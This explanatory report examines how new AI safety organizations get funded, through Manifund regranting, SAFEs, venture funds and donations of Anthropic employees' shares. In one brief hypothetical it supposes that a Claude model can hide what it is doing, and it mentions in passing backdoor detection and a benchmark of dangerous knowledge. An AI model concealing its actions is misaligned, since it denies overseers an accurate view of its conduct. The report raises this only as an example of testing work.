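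Becker also funded ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, and wrote that philanthropists were afraid to fund work on China, partly for political reasons and partly because they lacked expertise. ChinaTalk was running on $35,000 a year when regrantors gave it about $38,000, its first outside funding. It now has five full-time staff and money from Coefficient and Macroscopic.

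Habryka told Chen that, more broadly, grantmaking suffers when it is somebody's whole job, because they stop experiencing the field for themselves. He has a point, but in the LTFF's last years, its part-time managers were too busy with other work to make many grants. Regranting has the same weakness, since many of the Future Fund's regrantors were inactive. Manifund can at least give an inactive regrantor's next budget to somebody else.

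### Friends funding friends

Manifund's first regrantors included Rachel Weinberg, who had a budget of $50,000. She was building Manifund's website and had just married Chen. When Manifund announced the regrantors, an anonymous commenter complained that she was the founder's partner, was young, and had no record of making grants.

Chen replied that Weinberg needed to make real grants to build a good tool for making them, and that Manifund had told its main donor. Weinberg agreed that nobody else would have hired her as a grantmaker. She said she had at first told Chen she didn't want the role, but she thought taking it had made the website much better. Another commenter suggested that $10,000 would have been enough for testing. Chen thought that would pay for only one grant, but Manifund's regrantors have made several useful grants for less, including the one to Long.

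Conflicts of interest are common in regranting because regrantors mostly fund people they know. Manifund allows these conflicts if the regrantor discloses them. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI, supported Timaeus in 2024 and disclosed that he was an informal adviser to the group and that FAR AI might earn some rent if Timaeus grew. Chen approved the grant and added that Manifund would very likely let Gleave fund a project at FAR AI itself.

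Manifund's disclosure rule is looser than Coefficient's, which can require an investigator to step aside. The reason is that Hubinger's history with Hoogland made his opinion worth having. But disclosure only helps if someone reads it and is willing to object, and Manifund's own check isn't designed to assess whether someone the regrantor didn't know deserved the money more.

Regranting can also keep funding decisions within a small group. In 2023 Abramovitch funded Hobbhahn and Lisa Thiergart, and both became regrantors in 2025. Manifund sees this as a strength, similar to successful startup founders going on to invest in other startups. Three of its regrantors were also the first reviewers for grantmaking.ai's $1 million round, so a founder who had failed to impress them at Manifund would have met the same reviewers there.

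Commenters in 2023 also noted that the first group of regrantors seemed to include nobody from Africa and few people from Asia. Manifund agreed that the group was "extremely US/Bay Area-centric". One regrantor who lived in Latin America replied that living there had basically no effect on their choices. By 2025 Manifund was looking for regrantors with contacts in Washington, London and China as well as the Bay Area. This is an improvement, but it still leaves out most of the world.

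### No second opinion

A former LTFF grantmaker warned Manifund in 2023 that they had done their best work as part of a team. Chen thought speed mattered more for grants below about $20,000 and was open to voting on those above about $100,000. In January 2024, a single regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, gave $190,000 to a student-led project to write test questions about dangerous knowledge. The grant turned out well, and researchers now widely use the resulting benchmark, WMDP, to test whether they can remove such knowledge from AI models. But a mistake of that size would have wasted almost a tenth of Manifund's initial budget.

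Regrantors who fund the same project don't always judge it independently. Weinberg and Ryan Kidd gave money to Timaeus partly because Hubinger had. In 2024, Gleave wrote that they had not had time to examine Timaeus's research in depth and didn't want others to defer to them.

Follow-up is uneven as well. That second Timaeus proposal asked for $670,000 and raised $80,680. In Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Hoogland reported that the team had not built the backdoor detector it proposed or started another of its four projects. That is forgivable, since the team raised only about an eighth of what it requested. But Hoogland posted this final report in August 2026, more than a year after the funded work had stopped.

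Manifund's own accounts concentrate on successes, so clear failures are hard to find in them. One mixed case is a 2024 survey of AI safety research by Gavin Leech. Richardson liked the result but noted that it got about half as many votes as the previous edition, that Leech never made a planned version for policymakers, and that Nanda, who had helped fund it, was less sure it had been a good grant. Some regrants go to groups that don't need a regrantor. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a regrantor who gave $25,000 to an established research program admitted that the money probably made little difference.

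### Public proposals

Because everything on Manifund is public, one regrant can attract other funders. Leech's survey got $9,000 from two regrantors. An Open Philanthropy employee then read about it in a Manifund post, and Open Philanthropy added $5,000. Manifund later wrote that Coefficient (Open Philanthropy's new name) had funded "the rest", but other donors gave $12,000.

Publicity has drawbacks for founders. A rival can read the plan, and a future employer can find a proposal that nobody funded. One commenter pointed out that this is worse for people with unusual names, who are easier to find with a search engine. Chen preferred to keep almost nothing private, but Manifund advised people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere. That rules out Manifund's public process for a founder working on, say, security flaws at an AI company.

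## Angel and venture investment

Some funders of new AI safety organizations want equity in return for their money. Angels invest their own wealth, and venture funds invest money they have raised from others. To raise money from either, a founder needs a company rather than a charity. The company needs a product and customers, or at least a believable plan for what it will sell and to whom.

Many safety projects have no potential customers. One example is More Light, a nonprofit that protects whistleblowers at AI companies. Few whistleblowers could pay for a team of legal and security experts, and their employers would not pay for one. More Light was one of eleven organizations in the first incubation program run by Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organizations, in London in the winter of 2024/25. According to Catalyze's published profile, More Light was looking for about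 $700,000 for its first year.

TamperSec, from the same program, is easier to imagine as a business. It is developing a box that encloses AI hardware, detects tampering, and deletes a secret key when it finds any. Data center owners have their own reasons to buy one, because tampering can let a thief copy an AI model.

Three of the eleven organizations were companies, and at least seven were nonprofits or expected to become nonprofits. Three of those seven were still considering a for-profit form. Luthien listed itself only as a nonprofit but later became a company.

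### How a SAFE works

Many first investments in startups use a SAFE. Suppose an angel pays $500,000 for one with a "post-money valuation cap" of $5 million. The cap is the highest company valuation at which the angel's money can turn into shares. "Post-money" means that the $5 million already includes the angel's $500,000 and any other money raised through SAFEs. The angel is therefore entitled to at least

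$500,000 ÷ $5,000,000 = 10%

of the company just before the next investors buy in.

A year later, a venture fund values the company at $12 million and invests $3 million, which makes it worth $15 million. The fund gets a fifth of the company, so everybody else's percentage shrinks by a fifth, which investors call dilution.

| | Before the fund invests | After | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 90% | 72% | $10.8M |
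| Angel | 10% | 8% | $1.2M |
| Venture fund | 0% | 20% | $3M |

The table leaves out shares for employees, which would shrink the founders' and the angel's percentages further.

If the company does badly, the angel gets a larger percentage, because a standard SAFE converts at the lower of the two valuations. At a valuation of $4 million before the new money, the $500,000 would buy 12.5% instead of 10%, and the difference would come out of the founders' share. Extra SAFEs also reduce the founders' share. If a second angel invests $500,000 on the same terms, that angel gets another 10%, the first angel still has 10%, and the founders drop to 80%. Founders who raise money in several small pieces can easily give away more of the company than they intended.

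Unlike a loan, a SAFE has no interest or repayment date, and the investor usually has no vote until it turns into shares. If somebody buys the company for $20 million before that happens, an angel who invested $500,000 for a share of about 10% gets about $2 million. If the price is $3 million, a 10% share would be worth $300,000, so the angel can take back the $500,000 instead. If the company closes with no money left, the angel gets nothing.

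### What investors expect in return

An angel investor who cares about AI safety may be willing to lose the money. A venture fund has to repay its own backers, and most of its companies will fail, so it needs a few enormous successes.

Suppose a fund puts $500,000 into each of 20 companies and wants to triple its $10 million. If one company provides the whole return, and later rounds have cut the fund's stake in it to 5%, that company has to be worth $600 million. A firm that tests AI models, employs 30 people and sells for $20 million might have done excellent work, but with the same 5% stake the fund would receive only $1 million.

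A donor can count a 10-person research group as a great success if its ideas spread, but a venture fund needs somebody to eventually pay a lot for the group. This rules out venture money even for many organizations with paying customers, such as a consultancy that is useful to the field and covers its costs but doesn't plan to grow.

Investors protect themselves through contracts. Venture funds usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back from a sale before the founders receive anything. They often ask for a board seat and a veto over some major decisions, and make founders earn their own shares over several years so that a founder who leaves early doesn't keep a large stake.

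*In Pursuit of Good & Gold*, a law article on impact investment by Geczy, Jeffers and colleagues, describes venture contracts as a way to sharpen employees' incentives to make a profit. It argues that a second goal adds risk, both by threatening profits and by making the incentives harder to design. If a safety company misses its sales target, for instance, its investors may not be able to tell whether the staff sold badly or turned down a customer on principle. Founders can expect ordinary investors to ask about this risk.

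### Where the money comes from

Halcyon Futures gives nonprofits seed grants of up to $3 million and invests up to $5 million in companies, "and sometimes much more", according to Manifund. It also gives up to $500,000 to people changing careers. Applicants can approach it only by email.

Halcyon says it has helped launch 30 organizations and companies and that they have raised $500 million in follow-on funding. That averages about $17 million each, but one or two companies could account for most of the total, and Halcyon does not separate investments from donations.

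Several venture funds also specialize in this area, including the Safe AI Fund, Lionheart Ventures, Juniper Ventures and Mythos Ventures. Their interests differ, so a founder should look at what each has backed. Lionheart, for example, invests in "transformative technologies" more broadly.

Accelerators and incubators, such as Seldon Lab, offer help as well as money. Manifund and Mox, a San Francisco workspace, run Surplus, an incubator for software startups. Surplus planned to start its first three-month program in late July 2026. It had raised $1.5 million for the first batch, or at most $150,000 per startup if it took ten.

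Entrepreneurs First, a startup program that invests in founders, has run a track for defensive technology called def/acc. The track covers more than AI safety, and some of its companies may do little to reduce catastrophic risks. In October 2026, Entrepreneurs First and BlueDot announced Fulcrum, which is specifically for AI safety. It starts with a seven-day remote challenge. BlueDot will consider finishers for grants, and Entrepreneurs First will consider them for its fellowships and investments. Fulcrum could suit people who have not yet chosen between starting a nonprofit and starting a company. By November, the organizers had not published funding amounts or deadlines.

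| Source | What a founder can get | Published amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Halcyon Futures | Grant or investment | Grants up to $3M, investments up to $5M or more |
| AISTOF | Grant, investment or loan | Investments of $350,000 and $400,000 |
| Surplus | Seed funding and a three-month program | $1.5M for the first batch |
| BlueDot | Seed Grant, in some cases for a company | $20,000 to $200,000 |
| Fulcrum | BlueDot grant or Entrepreneurs First investment | None |

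Companies can sometimes get research money without selling shares. In September 2026 Mercor, a company whose platform connects AI developers with human experts, committed $5 million to safety research. Public benefit corporations and small startups in the US or UK can apply, as can universities and nonprofit research organizations, but startups that sell AI training data cannot. The money can cover costs such as researchers' hours and running AI models, so it is better suited to testing an idea than to building a sales team.

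### How many of Catalyze's first eleven raised money?

Catalyze Impact introduces the organizations it incubates to a Seed Funding Network of donors and investors. In its account of the first cohort, Catalyze says that "a number of these young organizations" had received initial funding through the network, but it doesn't say how many, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

According to the individual profiles, Luthien had a seed grant from AISTOF that covered part of its $500,000 target, and TamperSec listed SFF and Entrepreneurs First among its supporters. So at least two of the eleven had outside backing, though not necessarily through Catalyze's network.

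The profiles are more useful for showing how much founders ask for at this stage. Anchor Research, which tests how AI agents behave over days or weeks, wanted $50,000 to $200,000. Lyra Research wanted $100,000 for six months, largely to run AI models. Wiser Human, which stress-tests safeguards, wanted $400,000. One angel or one small grantmaker could provide any of these amounts. TamperSec, which has to design and build hardware, hoped for up to $2 million.

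An investor's first check to a company can also be a donation. One company in the cohort, still in stealth, wanted $400,000 for three technical cofounders and startup costs, and was open to both donations and investments. A donation would have left the founders with more of the company, while an investment would have given the backer some chance of getting the money back to fund something else.

### Goodfire's three rounds

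Goodfire shows how quickly investment can grow when ordinary venture funds become interested. The company studies what happens inside AI models and builds tools based on that research. It raised $7 million in a seed round in August 2024. In April 2025 it raised $50 million in a round that Menlo Ventures led and Anthropic joined. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation.

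If that valuation includes the new money, the latest investors got 12% of the company. A hypothetical investor who held 10% after the seed round, then lost a fifth of that stake to dilution in 2025 and 12% of what remained in 2026, would still own about 7%, worth roughly $88 million on paper. Venture funds will risk money on a company with hardly any revenue because returns like this are possible.

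Goodfire has raised $207 million across three rounds, more than three times what SFF recommended in its whole 2026 Main Round. Few other safety companies will raise close to that much. Goodfire's work matters to AI developers for commercial as well as safety reasons, since a company that understands its model better can also improve it. A startup that monitors compliance with an AI treaty would have no customers for that service until governments signed one.

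Some safety companies start as nonprofits and seek investment only after building a reputation, as Apollo Research did before its 2026 round.

### Charities that invest

*A grant isn't always the right tool* (Anderson and Brown, 2026) argues that more foundations should make program-related investments, because money they lend or invest can come back and fund something else. Only a small fraction of foundations make them, probably in part because of the legal work, especially when a simple grant could support the same project.

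A charitable funder that makes a grant to a company gets no share of the proceeds if the company is sold. Suppose the funder gives a startup $500,000 and somebody later buys the startup for $20 million. If the funder had used the SAFE in the earlier example, it would have received about $2 million, which instead goes to the founders and other shareholders. They may have earned it, but the funder could have spent it on four more startups.

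In the 2026 theme rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, companies could ask for either a grant or an investment. Founders will generally prefer a grant, but a funder may reasonably want shares when a company has a good chance of making its owners rich. A grant makes more sense for work the company plans to give away, such as a safety test that anyone can use.

Coefficient Giving will consider funding a public benefit corporation (PBC) if the work has a clear charitable purpose and fits its mission. The founders should also have a reason to think that a PBC would be more effective than a nonprofit. Coefficient warns that funding a company makes the process somewhat slower and more complicated. This also applies to founders who apply through Project Tailwind.

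In October 2026, Coefficient announced that it would by default donate its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that pays for mosquito nets. Good Ventures won't keep a stake in these companies either. AMF's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that Coefficient adopted the policy because it wants its work on AI policy to be credibly independent.

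Coefficient wants to avoid a conflict of interest with its funding of groups that work on AI policy. If one of those groups campaigned for a law that made AI companies pay for outside safety tests, and Coefficient owned 10% of a testing company, opponents would say that Coefficient was lobbying for its own profits, even if the law was an excellent idea. Giving the shares to a malaria charity removes most of that objection.

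Coefficient would still have some interest in how the companies do, because its staff will want the ones they chose to succeed. Coefficient has also supported AMF for 15 years and made its largest grant to AMF in August 2026. If the shares become very valuable, Coefficient could give AMF less of its own money and spend the difference elsewhere. This incentive is much weaker than owning the shares, and AMF says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion in new funding over six years, so it could still put Coefficient's grants to good use.

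Under this policy, profits from Coefficient's investments will pay for mosquito nets, while profits from AISTOF's investments through Manifund can pay for more AI safety projects. Coefficient is giving up a possible source of future funding for the field in exchange for credibility, which seems a good trade for an organization with so much influence on AI policy. A small fund that makes no policy grants has less reason to do the same.

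AMF reports that Coefficient expects its investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, according to Manifund. Coefficient also expects to make only several investments over the coming years, and grants will remain its main way of giving. If both expectations are right, a typical investment would be in the tens of millions, far more than most new companies need at the start.

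### Does investment help or distort safety work?

Supporters of investment argue that it brings in people who would never donate. This is convincing for Goodfire, whose later investors were mostly putting money into a promising technology company. It is less convincing for the specialist funds and angels, some of whom would otherwise give their money to nonprofits. Tallinn, Macroscopic and AISTOF can each choose between a grant and an investment, so investing in a company may leave them with less to give to research groups.

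Venture money also depends on some of the same fortunes as donations. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people familiar with AI safety funding how likely it was that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would lose about 80% of their value within two years. One said that Claude had estimated 10% and that they would have guessed higher, if anything. Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth is heavily tied to AI too. Investment gives founders more people to ask for money, but it doesn't protect them much against a crash in AI, because a safety startup could lose its investors and main customers at the same time as nonprofits lose their donors.

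The other argument for investment is that a company finds out fairly quickly whether anyone wants its product, because customers who don't want it stop paying. A nonprofit can spend years writing software that no AI developer installs, as long as its funders like the idea. Companies can also offer employees shares, which helps them recruit engineers from firms that do the same.

Software incubators such as Surplus add that charities can be customers. A nonprofit research group can pay a startup for tools instead of building its own. This could create a market even where AI companies won't pay, but donations would fund it. These startups would still depend on grantmakers, though they would also have to please the researchers who use their products.

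The main objection is that customers may want something other than risk reduction. Coefficient Giving tells founders that a for-profit's revenue "won't necessarily track the impact you care about". AI developers have good commercial reasons to buy a tool that makes their models more reliable, but much less reason to pay for evidence that a model is too dangerous to release. A startup that needs to double its sales this year will probably build the reliability tool, even if its founders think the evidence matters more.

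TamperSec's fundraising plan shows where this pressure might appear. The company wanted up to $1.5 million in investment for product development and another $500,000 for a system that would let people check the results of outside security assessments without revealing how to attack the hardware. That system would also help TamperSec's competitors and the public, so an investor has little reason to pay for it, and it is the obvious thing to cut if money gets tight. Funding the system with a grant and the product with investment would suit the two projects better than either source alone.

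Another example is the stealth company in Catalyze's cohort, whose founder, Jacques Thibodeau, was building AI agents and tools to speed up safety research. The company planned to share some of its infrastructure only with vetted researchers and organizations. One reason was the risk of misuse, which would worry a nonprofit just as much. The other was to preserve the company's "moat", its advantage over competitors. Protecting a moat is normal for a startup, but it could keep useful tools from other safety researchers. Thibodeau's answer was that a for-profit could increase its impact faster, which may well be true if the product works.

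Both examples show the founders' early plans, before investors had much influence, and neither shows a company abandoning its mission. Nonprofits face similar pressure from their funders. How the two compare depends on who the company's customers are. TamperSec's customers should want hardware that nobody can secretly modify. An organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior has a harder problem, because the developer paying for the test may not want to hear the result.

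Founders can write some protections for their safety mission into contracts. For example, a company that evaluates AI models can insist on the right to publish its findings, or limit how much of its revenue comes from any one AI developer. Founders can also keep a majority of board seats, choose investors who have already accepted that safety may sometimes cost them money, and incorporate as a public benefit corporation.

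These protections get weaker as a company raises more money. The founders in the SAFE example own 72% after their first venture round. After two more rounds that each sell 20% of the company, they would have about 46%, too little to outvote everyone else with ordinary shares. In Delaware, the board and a majority of voting shares can generally turn a PBC back into an ordinary company. Founders can ask for shares with extra votes, but investors may refuse or want a lower price in return. Such terms are easiest to negotiate before the company urgently needs money, and a founder who already has a grant can more easily turn an investor down.

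## Donors who own shares in AI companies

Many employees of AI companies own shares in their employer and plan to donate some of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Roughly half of its approximately 5,300 employees take part in its program for donating shares. A few of these people could together pay for a new organization's first year without asking a foundation. So far, little of their wealth has visibly reached new AI safety organizations.

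### From an employee's shares to a founder's bank account

AI companies usually grant employees stock that "vests" over several years, meaning they gain full ownership of it in portions. When the company's rules allow it, employees can give vested shares to a donor-advised fund (DAF). Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic works with DAF providers such as Daffy. Giving shares is usually better for tax than selling them and giving the cash, because the donor avoids capital gains tax on the shares' growth. For someone who joined early, that growth may be nearly all of the shares' value.

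Anthropic then adds shares of its own, according to plan documents in its securities filing that Canelakes (2026) describes in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. For employees who joined by 2024, it adds three shares for every one they donate, on up to half of their stock. For later hires, it adds one share for every one they donate, on up to a quarter of their stock. The table shows what this means for two employees who each have $10 million of stock.

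| | Joined by 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 3 for 1 | 1 for 1 |
| A $1M gift becomes | $4M | $2M |
| Largest gift Anthropic will match | $5M | $2.5M |
| Total for charity at that limit | $20M | $5M |
| Stock the employee keeps | $5M | $7.5M |

The matching shares are non-voting Class N stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says these shares generally turn into ordinary Class A stock when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, so a charity should be able to sell them like any other shares.

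The charity that runs the donor-advised fund (DAF) sells the shares, and the employee recommends a grant. If the charity approves, it pays the new organization or its fiscal sponsor. DAFs have no annual payout requirement, so the employee can also wait. They have already received the tax deduction, so they have no tax incentive to recommend a grant sooner.

The match also affects which founders get money. An early employee with $1 million of stock could sell it, pay the tax and invest the rest in a safety startup. Donating the same stock would put $4 million into a DAF, including the match. An employee who cares mainly about the effect of the money would need a very good reason to choose the startup, so more of this money will probably go to nonprofits and sponsored projects than to companies.

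### When employees can give

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion. The stock opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $87.64 on November 23, its third day of trading. At those prices, 40,000 shares held in a donor-advised fund would have been worth $4.46 million at the open and $3.51 million at the later close, so a donor who promised founders $4 million on the first morning would no longer have had enough in those shares to cover it.

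Most existing shareholders agreed to a "lock-up", a period after a listing when they cannot sell. Anthropic's lasts up to 180 days for most holders, or until about May 17, 2027, and could end sooner after the company reports its first-quarter results. Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring. The cofounders have the longest lock-up, up to 365 days, though they may be able to sell some shares after about 180.

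Directors, officers, consultants, and current and former employees other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price. The lock-up ends for about 1.3 billion more shares on four dates between December 15 and February 2, but these include Class N stock, most of which belongs to business partners such as cloud companies.

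A founder who will run out of money in March shouldn't rely on a rich friend at Anthropic unless that friend has confirmed they can already sell their shares. Even if the friend gives shares in May, the donor-advised fund (DAF) still has to sell them, check the recipient and send the grant. Summer 2027 is a more realistic date for most of this money.

### Pledged, donated and granted

Headlines about Anthropic's charitable wealth combine pledges, donations and grants, which are money at different stages. A pledge is a statement of intent to give. A donation is complete when the shares belong irrevocably to a charity. A grant is money that has reached an organization doing the work, and it is the only one of the three that can pay a founder's salary.

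On the day of the listing, the news site TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's charitable commitments were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. That estimate left out the cofounders' personal pledges. The table includes those pledges and uses the $83 offer price, with share counts and estimates from Canelakes.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cofounders' pledges | $112B | An intention they can withdraw |
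| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70B | Shares in a company that Anthropic owns |
| Anthropic's match | $46B | An estimate, based on employees' pledges |
| Employees' pledged shares | $20B | An estimate, with most shares unavailable until spring |

The largest row, the stock that Anthropic's seven cofounders say they will give away, is also the least certain. They have pledged 80% of their holdings, but the securities filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they have not settled when they will give or to whom. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that they could use charities, private foundations, DAFs or something else. The $80 billion in that title is based on the last private share price, and within a month the stock market valued the same pledge at over $30 billion more.

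Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into the Public Benefit Fund, a limited liability company that it wholly owns. The shares have therefore not gone to an independent charity. The board can add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a set baseline. TechCrunch reports that the baseline is the offer price. If so, the board could first add shares when the price reaches about $124.50 a share.

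The fund does not look like a promising source of seed money. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its safety research in-house because that work also has commercial value. For the fund, it suggests large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct payments to specific groups of people, and it discusses workers whose jobs AI disrupts. A three-person research group is too small and unconventional to fit these suggestions. Anthropic has promised more details about how it will run the fund but has given no date for the first grants.

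Employees matter more to founders because each of them can choose a recipient alone. TechCrunch's estimate is that they have pledged about $23 billion at $95 a share, and that Anthropic will add about $53 billion, or $2.30 for every dollar. If Anthropic matches every pledge in full, about 65% of the pledged stock must come from people who get the higher rate:

0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 1 = 2.30

Early employees control an even larger share of the charitable money than of the pledged stock, because Anthropic's matching quadruples their gifts and only doubles everyone else's. If half of the 5,300 employees take part, participants have an average of about $29 million each to give, including the match. The typical participant will have much less, since a few hundred early employees probably hold most of the money.

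Anthropic has begun to record the cost of this generosity as a non-cash expense, the journalist Cory Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. The new shares also dilute every other shareholder's stake. By TechCrunch's figures, the match alone would come to about 3% of Anthropic.

Pledged money can take a long time to reach charities, as one smaller gift shows. In November, Anthropic promised local nonprofits $50 million, to be spent through 2027 from a donor-advised fund that the San Francisco Foundation holds. The first $500,000, or 1% of the pledge, went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and two other local groups. That pace is normal, but it means that most of the $50 million reported in the news isn't immediately available to a charity that needs money this month.

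### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's board, holds 26% of the company. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the stake at about $130 billion. That implies OpenAI is worth $500 billion, its valuation in late 2025, so the figure may be out of date.

The foundation has started to spend, though slowly compared with its wealth. By late September 2026 it had announced seven commitments worth $815 million and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report that Manifund cites. It plans to invest at least $1 billion within a year, but it counts a grant when it approves the agreement, not when it sends the money.

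AI safety is a small part of the foundation's work. One of its three priority programs, "AI resilience", covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Founders still can't apply for safety money, but the foundation was hiring a program officer for AI model safety in November, and founders may do better once someone has that job. For now, founders with an unusual idea have many more chances to find someone who likes it among the few thousand Anthropic employees.

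### The first wave came from investors

Wealth from AI companies has helped fund AI safety for years, but it belonged mostly to early investors. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main funder, was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic, also invested in the round.

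These investors back four of the funders in Manifund's overview: Coefficient Giving, SFF, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences. Together the four expect to give almost $1.2 billion in 2026, nearly two-thirds of the overview's total. Much of that money did not come from Anthropic, since Moskovitz was already rich from Facebook and Schmidt from Google. It is impossible to say which of their grants to new organizations came from AI profits.

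Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Their spokesperson did not name the nonprofit. If it sells the shares and gives the money to AI safety, it could fund many new organizations, but outsiders can't tell whether it plans to.

Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues led a larger Anthropic round, of $580 million, in 2022. The FTX Future Fund might later have spent some of the gains. But after FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the Anthropic shares to repay creditors, so founders who are waiting for AI wealth have already seen expected funding disappear once.

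### Have employees started anything yet?

Public examples of AI safety organizations whose first funding came from an AI company employee's shares are hard to find. Leo Gao, who has worked at OpenAI, tried self-funded regranting through Manifund, but a $10,000 grant can cover only a small research project, not an organization's salaries. Other lab employees have regranted mostly other people's money.

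Some cases have probably gone unreported. A DAF lets its donor stay anonymous, and an employee who gives $50,000 to a former colleague has no reason to announce it. Employees also had few opportunities to sell shares until the listing. The lack of known examples is therefore weak evidence of what will happen in 2027, but people who expect many new organizations are relying on a forecast rather than on past cases.

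The AI companies' joint safety fund is a discouraging precedent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with just over $10 million. Manifund reports that the fund has announced no new grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down, even though its backers are worth far more than they were three years ago. The fund gave company money rather than employees' own, so individual donors may well behave differently.

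Employees who don't want to look for founders themselves can use an existing funder, and several are competing for them. They ask for quite different amounts:

| Option for a donor | Usual minimum |
|---|---|
| Regranting their own money through Manifund | $50,000 |
| Lightcone Commons | A reasonable chance of giving $50,000 in the next round |
| Longview's private funds | $100,000 |
| Working with Coefficient | $250,000 a year |
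| Longview's advice | $1 million a year |

If most AI company employees give their money to Coefficient or Longview to distribute, founders will be applying to the same grantmakers as before, with larger budgets. A founder whom those grantmakers have rejected would have thousands of new people to ask if employees chose grantees themselves. Busy engineers will probably prefer to delegate, at least at first, but Lightcone Commons would let them delegate to evaluators who disagree with the large foundations.

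### How much will arrive?

In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, published a widely shared estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year in additional giving from AI wealth. Pollard describes the lower figure as "napkin math" based on the valuations of the leading US AI companies, and as "intended" giving. The estimate therefore depends on those valuations holding up and on the owners giving what they say they will.

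The figures above allow a rough check. The four Anthropic sources add up to about $248 billion at the offer price, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake brings the total to $378 billion. Donors would have to give away about 10% of that every year to reach $37 billion, and 26% to reach $100 billion. The total leaves out OpenAI's employees and everyone at other companies, so the true percentages would be somewhat lower. But US private foundations generally have to pay out only about 5% a year, and many pay out little more. At 5%, the $378 billion would yield $19 billion a year.

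A fall in share prices would reduce the amount further. If AI companies lost 80% of their value, the same pledges, paid at the same pace, would produce $7.4 billion a year instead of $37 billion.

The skeptics Pollard interviewed focus on how slowly rich people give. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, points out that spending philanthropic money is hard work and doesn't happen automatically. Neither Soskis nor Garg offers an alternative figure.

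Soskis sees a reason to expect more from this generation. People who think AI could bring either disaster or enormous progress within a few years have less reason to build a foundation that lasts a century. Adam Nash, chief executive of Daffy, also expects them to give quickly, but Daffy runs DAFs and would benefit if they opened accounts. The match gives employees a strong incentive to put shares into a DAF but no obvious incentive to take money out.

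Even a very large total might not do much for AI safety. Charities that fight poverty or help animals are preparing for the same donors. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has invested in a supply of mobile phones to reach more people. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that at least one Anthropic cofounder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a government savings program for children.

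If AI safety got 2% of $37 billion, it would receive $740 million a year, less than Coefficient alone expects to give in 2026. If it got 10%, it would receive $3.7 billion, twice what Manifund expects from all the funders it lists. Nobody has good evidence for either percentage. Many employees joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, which suggests a higher figure, but some may feel they already work on safety in their jobs and would rather donate to other causes, such as malaria nets.

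### Taking money from the people you judge

Suppose a new group tests AI models for dangerous behavior, and Anthropic employees pay for most of its first year. The group then discovers that the latest Claude model can hide what it is doing. If the group publishes this finding, Anthropic's share price may fall, leaving the group's donors with less to give.

The direct financial effect is small. A 5% fall in the share price would take $200,000 from a $4 million DAF that has not yet sold its shares, and the donor could still afford to renew a $100,000 grant. The donors' personal ties to the company are harder to dismiss. They work at Anthropic, believe in what it is doing, and may have built the model in question. Even if they make no threats, a founder who needs a second grant can guess how they will feel about the headline.

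The choice of recipients may matter even more. Most people who work at a leading AI company think it is better to build powerful AI carefully than to leave it to others, so a campaign to stop the development of such systems will find few supporters among them. If these donors become a large part of the field, groups that share their outlook will grow faster, even if no donor interferes with a finding.

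Owning shares doesn't give charities much influence over the company. Anthropic's cofounders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share. Each cofounder has a say in how those votes are used while holding at least 2% of the ordinary stock they had at the listing, so they can give away nearly all of that stock without losing control. A separate trust can appoint most of the board. Two agreements also let Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote the shares of charitable shareholders, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. A charity covered by these agreements benefits when the share price rises but cannot use its votes to object to the company's conduct.

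The OpenAI Foundation has a more obvious conflict of interest. Its wealth is OpenAI stock, and it chooses OpenAI's directors. If an organization uses the foundation's money to test OpenAI's models, its funder controls the company it is testing, although a foundation that takes its mission seriously should want to hear bad news.

Employees can still be good donors despite these problems. They understand the technology, often know which researchers are good, and disagree with each other about many things. Staff at an organization with grants from five of them may well feel freer than staff at one that depends entirely on Coefficient.

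The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties active in AI policy. It can do this because it has plenty of other donors. A founder with only one offer of funding would find it much harder to be this strict. The rule does not mention investors, and Macroscopic, which worked with Astralis on its autumn call for proposals, was an early investor in Anthropic.

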